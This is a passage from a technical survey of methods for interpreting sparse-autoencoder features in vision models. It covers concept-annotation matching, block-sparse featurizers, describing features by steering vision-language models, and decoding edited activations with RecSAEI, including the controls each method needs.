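All the SAEs reproduced the activations well, but their autointerpretability scores varied widely. Matching pursuit had the highest autointerpretability scores and some of the lowest monosemanticity scores. Across the 27 combinations, neither score correlated strongly with the other or with standard measures such as sparsity. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same SAEs by using different measures.

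These results are weaker evidence against vision SAEs in general. Two of the three types were hardly sparse, with a fifth or a half of all features active at once, whereas the SAE in *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses about eight of its 32,000 features. Chiaburu and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score can come from the captions or the language model. For example, if the captions omit the sheen on a feather, an explanation based on them cannot identify a feature for sheen.

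Two checks suggest that the score measures something relevant. In one SAE, shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01. In a survey, 16 people explained two features and predicted their activations, and the language model tended to do well on the images where people did well. The correlation was 0.62, but it is based on only 14 images and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

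### Checking features against labelled properties

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, start from properties that people have already labelled, such as a bird's striped belly. They treat each feature as either active or inactive on an image and look for a group of features that matches the label, counting the group as active if any member is. They measure the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of images activating the group that have the property with the share of images with the property that activate the group. If 40 photographs show striped bellies and each of two features is active on a different half of them and on no other photographs, each feature alone scores 0.67, but together they score 1.

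A feature matched to "striped belly" could still be responding to something that accompanies stripes, so the researchers also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one property. In one pair, the belly changes from solid to striped, so features matched to "striped belly" should become active and those matched to "solid belly" should become inactive. This tests the property directly, unlike a heatmap or a set of similar photographs, but it works only for properties that someone has labelled and that an image generator can change without altering much else.

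SAEs trained on DINOv2 and CLIP matched the labels better when they had more features. But their features also tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes, so moderately sized SAEs gave the best compromise. One reason for the better matches is that a larger set of features offers more chances for accidental ones. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE with random weights achieves with the same procedure. Of the measures they evaluated, only their matching score and their test with image pairs reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

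*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar problem in language models. It tested SAEs whose encoder or decoder kept random weights throughout training. A simple classifier predicting properties of the text from five features did only 3–8% worse with these SAEs than with fully trained ones. The result may not carry over to vision, but it is a reason to distrust any success rate for vision SAEs reported without a random baseline.

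### Concepts that fill more than one direction

All these tests treat a feature as a single direction, with one number for its strength. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found pairs of features with nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts, which may be two ends of a single scale. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that many visual concepts vary along several such scales. They propose block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks and select whole blocks:

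x̃ = Σ_g z_g D_g

D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g contains one coordinate for each of them. In the TopK variants, only the k blocks with the largest norms ‖z_g‖ are active. In an ordinary SAE, each block has one direction.

The coordinates can separate the presence of a concept from its form. Suppose a two-dimensional block represents curves, and the angle of z_g gives a curve's orientation. Two curves with coordinates (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are equally strong, since both have a norm of 5, but they are 90 degrees apart in the block. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) would respond to the first with 5 and to the second with 0. An SAE would need more features to cover the other orientations, and each would look like a separate curve detector.

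In InceptionV1, one block was active for curves of every orientation. Under this interpretation, the additional curve detectors Gorton found were parts of one continuous feature. The block could use up to 16 dimensions, but three simple patterns accounted for 89% of its variation. These patterns repeat once, twice and three times, respectively, as a curve rotates 360 degrees.

The researchers also tested their method on synthetic data made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Their blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data follow the structure that the method assumes, so this test favours blocks. In more informative tests on DINOv3, blocks with two to four dimensions described its activations in fewer bits than single directions did, at the same accuracy. Even when blocks could have 16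 dimensions, they used about three on average. A shorter description doesn't prove that the network treats each block as one concept. One block ranged from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, which a person might count as one concept or two.

Explaining what a feature responds to in a single photograph means identifying both which concept is present and which form it takes. A heatmap of the norm shows only where the concept is present. Fel and colleagues therefore colour each patch by its position within the block, along the three directions in which the block varies most. In a photograph of a rabbit, for example, the eyes and nose get different colours within a block for faces. Top-activating examples may show other forms of the concept, so to explain a response to a rabbit's nose, one should look at patches from other images that lie near the nose patch in the block.

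The colours show that the eyes and the nose differ, but not in which property. To examine lighting, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, moving the sun and keeping everything else fixed. The norm of one block rose and fell with the brightness of the scene. The object's identity can't explain this change because it stayed the same, but moving the sun also moves the shadows.

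## Changing a feature inside the network and viewing the result

Moving the sun in a rendered scene changes the image. One can also keep the image fixed and change the strength of a feature inside the network. The altered activations are numbers, so two methods from 2026 use a second model to make them readable to a person. In one, a language model describes the altered activations, and in the other, a decoder turns them back into an image.

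### Asking a language model what it sees

A vision-language model consists of an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, and a language model that reads the encoder's output together with text. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use such models to describe features from sparse autoencoders. They give the encoder a plain white image and steer it, which means that they add a multiple of the feature's direction w to the vector h_p at every position p in one layer:

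h′_p = h_p + α w

They choose the strength α using a separate set of 500 features. The later layers of the encoder process the altered vectors as usual, and the language model then describes the highlighted element in one sentence. Since the image is blank, anything specific in the description should come from the added direction.

The usual alternative is to show the language model the photographs that activate the feature most, either overlaid with a heatmap or with the inactive patches masked out. Ferrando and colleagues use five photographs from ImageNet. They also test a hybrid, Steering-informed Top-k, which shows the same five photographs and adds the feature's direction while the encoder processes them. For one feature, the model's description from the photographs alone was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With steering and a blank image, it described a cluster of thin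 branches with small, dark berries, and with the hybrid its description was "Flowering tree branch".

Steering needs only one blank image per feature, whereas finding the photographs that activate a feature most strongly means running the encoder on a whole dataset. But steering on a blank image can't show why the feature responded to a particular photograph. The description it produces is a global explanation, like a feature visualisation in words.

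### Four scores for a description

The first of the study's four scores is mask overlap. A segmentation model marks the patches S that fit the description, and the researchers compare them with the patches F where the feature is active:

IoU = |S ∩ F| / |S ∪ F|

If the feature is active on 10 patches and the description fits 20, with 8 in common, the overlap is 8 out of 22 distinct patches, or 0.36. The second score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for the description and its vectors for the active parts of the photographs. Both scores use the five photographs from a separate test set that activate the feature most.

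The other two scores use synthetic images, as does *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for descriptions of units in vision networks. An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the synthetic-activation score is the feature's average activation on them. AUROC is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. *LINE* (2026) gives the formula

AUROC = (1 / (|A₀| |A₁|)) Σ_a Σ_b 1[a < b]

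where a runs over the activations A₀ on the photographs, b runs over the activations A₁ on the synthetic images, and 1[a < b] is 1 if a is smaller than b and 0 otherwise. If two synthetic images give 5 and 3, and three photographs give 0, 1 and 4, the synthetic image wins in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A useless description would score about 0.5.

The table gives the averages for two layers of the encoder in Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. The photographs had heatmaps over them.

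| Layer and method | Mask overlap | CLIP similarity | Synthetic activation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, steering | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Middle, photographs | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.364 | 0.791 |
| Middle, hybrid | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.505 | 0.838 |
| Later, steering | 0.204 | 0.182 | 1.473 | 0.773 |
| Later, photographs | 0.186 | 0.187 | 1.609 | 0.857 |
| Later, hybrid | 0.183 | 0.186 | 2.156 | 0.908 |

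Steering alone does well on mask overlap but worse than the photographs on the other three scores. The hybrid is best on the two synthetic scores in both layers, though the paper calls it best on all four. In the later layer, steering alone has the highest overlap, and the photographs alone slightly beat the hybrid on overlap and CLIP similarity.

To check whether the language model was guessing, the researchers also steered with random directions of the same length and with the directions of other features. On a sample of 1,000 features, AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 with random directions and 0.448 with other features' directions, and synthetic activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008 with both. The descriptions therefore depend on which direction is added. Mask overlap fell much less, from 0.204 to 0.149 with random directions and 0.138 with other features' directions, and CLIP similarity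 fell from 0.186 to 0.179 and 0.161. Because a description of the wrong feature still receives most of a typical score on these two measures, they are poor at separating good descriptions from bad ones.

AUROC can also score a description that is too narrow as highly as the correct one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures score a correct description above one that is too narrow or too broad. In one example, a unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The overlap between the images that activate the unit and the images that fit the description is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so the correct description scores highest. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests. AUROC failed, as did the difference in average activation between images with and without the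 concept. If the unit responds equally to dogs and cats, testing "dog" with synthetic images of dogs gives it the same AUROC as "pet".

Overlap was one of the five measures, but Oikarinen and colleagues compute it over a whole dataset. If the five photographs that activate a feature most strongly all show red birds, overlap computed on those five alone can't distinguish "red bird" from "bird".

### Background features described as animals

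The photographs that most strongly activate a feature often share a context, and the language model may describe that context instead of the feature. Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias. They took the 300 features whose mask overlap differed most between steering and photographs, and had Gemma 3 sort the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other". The table counts the features whose description was sorted into "background" under steering and "animal" under another method.

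| Model and display | Photographs | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 | 116 |
| Gemma 3, masks | 23 | 12 |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 | 117 |
| InternVL3, masks | 19 | 13 |

The paper gives the first count as 47.7% of the features, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%. The count for steering is 0 by definition, because the table includes only features that steering described as background. Since the researchers selected features on which the methods disagreed, the counts don't show how common the bias is among the 7,690 features in use in Gemma 3's middle layer.

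Masks hide an animal wherever the feature is inactive on it. They reduce the count from 125 to 23 without any steering, while adding steering to the heatmaps reduces it only to 116. Masking seems to be the better remedy here, and it takes less compute.

Some of the 125 cases may not be errors. An "Elsewhere" feature is active on the background but depends on the animal, so "grass" would get a higher mask overlap than "rabbit".

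### Editing a feature in the given photograph

Gu and colleagues, who had found bird features with nearly identical heatmaps and different meanings, start from the photograph they want to explain. Their method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI), changes the strength of one feature and decodes the result into an image. Let h be a patch token in the second-to-last layer, z the feature's strength on that patch and w its direction. The method multiplies the strength by γ and adds only the resulting difference to the token:

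h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Suppose z is 1.5, w is (0.6, 0.8) and the original token is (2, 3). With γ = 2, the token changes by (0.9, 1.2) and becomes (2.9, 4.2). With γ = 0, it changes by (−0.9, −1.2) and becomes (1.1, 1.8). With γ = 1, it stays the same. Because the method adds a difference to the original token, it keeps everything the SAE failed to reproduce. Decoding the SAE's approximation instead would mix the SAE's errors into the picture.

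Setting γ to 0 lowers the token's dot product with w from 3.6 to 2.1. It doesn't reach 0 because other features and the average activation also contribute in that direction.

The edit covers only the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. If six patches have strengths of 8, 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first three hold 17 of the 20, so the method adds a fourth to reach the minimum. Where the feature is inactive, z is 0 and the token stays the same however large γ is. RecSAEI therefore can't add a school bus to the iguana photograph by amplifying a bus feature that is inactive throughout it, whereas feature accentuation, which optimises the image itself, could add one.

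The edited tokens pass through the last layer of the encoder and then through a decoder. The decoder comes from a representation autoencoder, a design that Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They freeze an image encoder such as DINOv2 and train a second transformer to rebuild the photograph from the patch tokens. With x for the photograph and x̂ for the reconstruction, the training loss is

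L = ω_L · LPIPS(x̂, x) + L1(x̂, x) + ω_G λ · GAN(x̂, x)

L1 measures the difference in pixels, LPIPS measures the difference in another network's activations, and the GAN term penalises images that a separate network can distinguish from real photographs. The remaining symbols are weights.

Viewers compare the decoded images for several values of γ. Pale tail feathers, the tail's pose and flight had all explained the bird feature's examples equally well. Raising its value made the tail whiter, which suggests the feature responds to colour. Raising another feature in three ImageNet photographs generally produced more green herbs, so the effect isn't limited to one picture.

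### Tracing a [CLS] feature back to the patches

The decoder takes only patch tokens as input, so editing the final [CLS] token would not change the decoded image. To visualize a feature of that token, Gu and colleagues find the patch features that support it. Let y be the activation of the [CLS] feature.

1. Compute the gradient g_p of y with respect to each patch token p in the second-to-last layer, and keep the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the total gradient length.
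2. For each patch feature k with direction w_k, compute the sensitivity q_pk = g_p · w_k, the rate at which y rises as feature k becomes stronger on patch p.
3. Score each patch feature by σ_k = Σ_p |z_pk q_pk|, where z_pk is its strength on patch p, and keep the K features with the highest scores.
4. Combine their directions into v_p = Σ_k q_pk w_k and rescale the result to a chosen size.
5. Add it to the patch tokens or subtract it from them, run the last layer and decode.

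Suppose three features have strengths of 4, 2 and 0 on a patch, and sensitivities of 0.5, −0.6 and 3. Multiplying each strength by the absolute value of the sensitivity gives scores of 2, 1.2 and 0. With K = 2, the first two features are selected, and y is raised by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Ranking by sensitivity alone would have put the third feature first, although it is absent from the photograph. In one comparison with K = 128, 96% of the features chosen by sensitivity alone were inactive throughout the selected patches.

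A simpler option is to move the tokens along the gradient. The researchers compared the two methods on bird photographs by decoding each edit into a picture and running that picture through the encoder again. At one strength, the plain gradient raised the [CLS] feature by 342.5 inside the network, but the feature fell by 18.5 when measured from the decoded picture, which had collapsed into distorted colours. An equally large edit built from 256 patch features raised the activation by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 in the decoded picture. As with adversarial noise, an edit that greatly changes the activation inside the network may not correspond to any usable change in an image.

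The tracing also breaks a [CLS] feature into parts, such as the presence of an object, its colour and its shape. The same "Elsewhere" feature ranked highest in all three decompositions that Gu and colleagues show. This feature was active on the bird, though less strongly than on the background. The colour scale of its heatmaps made the bird look blank.

### Whether the pictures help predict a feature

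The researchers tested RecSAEI with the same prediction task they used for heatmaps, in which GPT-5.6-Terra must pick which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 features with reconstructions added to the evidence.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
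| Strongest examples and reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Strongest and weakest examples, and reconstructions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding reconstructions to strong and weak examples raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8% on NABirds but lowered it from 76.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, a second encoder, reconstructions raised accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. These gains are small compared with the 6.7 points that weak examples added on NABirds without any editing or decoding.

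The paper gives no confidence intervals. If all 5,000 answers in each setting were independent, the gain on NABirds would be about twice its standard error, and the loss on ImageNet less than one standard error. The true uncertainty may be larger, because answers about the same feature are related. In two side experiments with 200 NABirds features each, accuracy for the strongest examples was 63.4% and 70.6%, so accuracy depends heavily on which features are sampled. Still, gains in seven of eight settings are some evidence of a small, real benefit. When only strong examples were present, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 71.4%, which is too large a drop to dismiss as noise under the same independence assumption.

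The benefit also disappeared when GPT-5.6-Terra had to summarize the evidence in one sentence and predict from that. In one of the smaller experiments, adding reconstructions to strong and weak examples raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when the model predicted from the pictures, but accuracy stayed at about 67% when it predicted from a sentence. Gu and colleagues suggest that a sentence can't hold the extra information. Alternatively, the model may match the test photographs to the pictures by general resemblance, without identifying which property the feature encodes.

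### Whether an edited picture contains more of the feature

Strengthening a feature inside the network should produce a picture that activates the feature more. To check this, the researchers run each decoded picture back through the encoder and the SAE, and compare the feature's activation with its activation on the decoded picture of the unedited photograph. Direction correctness is the share of edits that move the activation the intended way. Monotonicity is the share of photographs for which every increase in strength raises the activation further.

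| Edited feature | Direction correctness | Monotonicity | Rank correlation of strength and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
| [CLS] | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

For patch features, more than a third of the edits failed, compared with about half expected by chance. If a picture is meant to show more of a feature but activates it less, it is no guide to what the feature encodes. The prediction test used patch features, so some of its pictures may have had this problem. Gu and colleagues attribute the better result for [CLS] features to the combination of many patch features, which support one another. Anyone using the method on a single photograph can repeat the check and discard the pictures that fail it.

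### What the second model may add

A decoded tail may turn white because of the feature, or partly because of what the decoder has learned about birds. The patch tokens don't determine every pixel, and the decoder's training favours filling in the rest with realistic detail. If most white-tailed birds in the training images had dark wing tips, the decoder might darken the wing tips as the tail turns white, even though the feature encodes nothing about wings.

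The decoder's input determines how much the decoder has to fill in. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reconstructions improve greatly when the decoder receives the sum of several layers instead of the last layer alone. RecSAEI's decoder receives only the last layer. Edited tokens also differ from the tokens the decoder was trained on. Zheng and colleagues had this problem with tokens generated by a diffusion model. They reduced it by adding noise to the tokens during training, but the reconstructions then lost fine detail.

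Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity have faced a more severe version of the problem. They used to treat a realistic picture as a sign of faithful decoding, because a method that extracted little from the brain rarely produced one. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) argues that generative models have made this sign unreliable. Suppose a faithful method produces a realistic picture 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 5% of the time. Seeing a realistic picture then multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 18. If a generative model raises the unfaithful method's rate to 85%, seeing a realistic picture multiplies the odds by only 1.06. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) extends the argument to generative models in science more widely.

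*BrainBits* (2024) found that such reconstructions use relatively little of the recorded brain activity, and that many of the details come from the generative model. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of mental image reconstruction, researchers have even obtained convincing pictures from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best one. This problem is smaller for RecSAEI, because its decoder receives 256 tokens of 1,024 numbers each and produces a single picture from them. But an edited bird that looks realistic is still not evidence that the feature encodes what changed.

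A language model that describes a feature can also add details from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines methods in which one language model describes another's activations, and reports that the descriptions often reflect the describing model's own knowledge of the world. When Ferrando and colleagues showed Gemma 3 a white image without steering, the two smaller versions correctly described a blank space. The largest version, which gave the best descriptions of steered features on average, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". A description that mentions a bird therefore needs comparing with the same model's output without steering. The tests with random directions show that a description as a whole depends on the feature, but they don't show that each detail does, such as the small, dark berries.

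### Network-only methods and possible controls

Feature accentuation uses only the network under study, so a second model can't add details to the picture. It also optimises the activation directly, whereas RecSAEI changes the tokens, and the resulting picture may not activate the feature more. However, accentuation can raise the activation with patterns that never occur in photographs, and the penalties that suppress these patterns also shape the picture.

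*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) describes the same trade-off for whole representations. Following the gradient alone leads to an image that has the right representation but doesn't look natural, while a diffusion model conditioned on the representation produces a natural-looking image with the same representation. The diffusion model can also generate several images from one representation, which doesn't determine the details that vary between them. The decoder in RecSAEI produces only one image, so a viewer can't see which details could have been different.

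Gu and colleagues compare each edited picture with the decoded picture of the unedited photograph. This cancels out errors that the decoder makes in both, but not errors that arise from the edit, such as the dark wing tips. Running the edited picture through the encoder again doesn't catch those errors either, because the white tail raises the activation whether or not the wing tips have changed.

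Editing with the wrong feature is a stronger control. In the work on [CLS] features, the researchers compared the highest-ranked patch features with active ones chosen at random. Editing the highest-ranked features changed the [CLS] feature by 7.70 on average, while editing the random ones changed it by 0.23. Part of the difference came from larger edits to the highest-ranked features, but even for edits of equal size, their effect was more than seven times as great. This supports the tracing, but it doesn't test what the pictures show. To test that, one could give GPT-5.6-Terra reconstructions made with another feature's direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their descriptions. If accuracy on NABirds still rose to 74.8%, the gain would come from having more pictures, not from seeing the right feature change.

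*BrainBits* recommends reporting both the score the generative model reaches without the brain data and the score it would reach with perfect decoding. For RecSAEI, the wrong-feature reconstructions would provide the first score. A second decoder, trained on different photographs, would help check individual details. If wing tips darken with only one decoder, the darkening probably comes from that decoder's training.

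Once a decoded picture has suggested a property, one can test it without the decoder. As with the iguana's colour and texture, one can change the tail and the wing tips separately in the original photograph and measure the feature after each edit.
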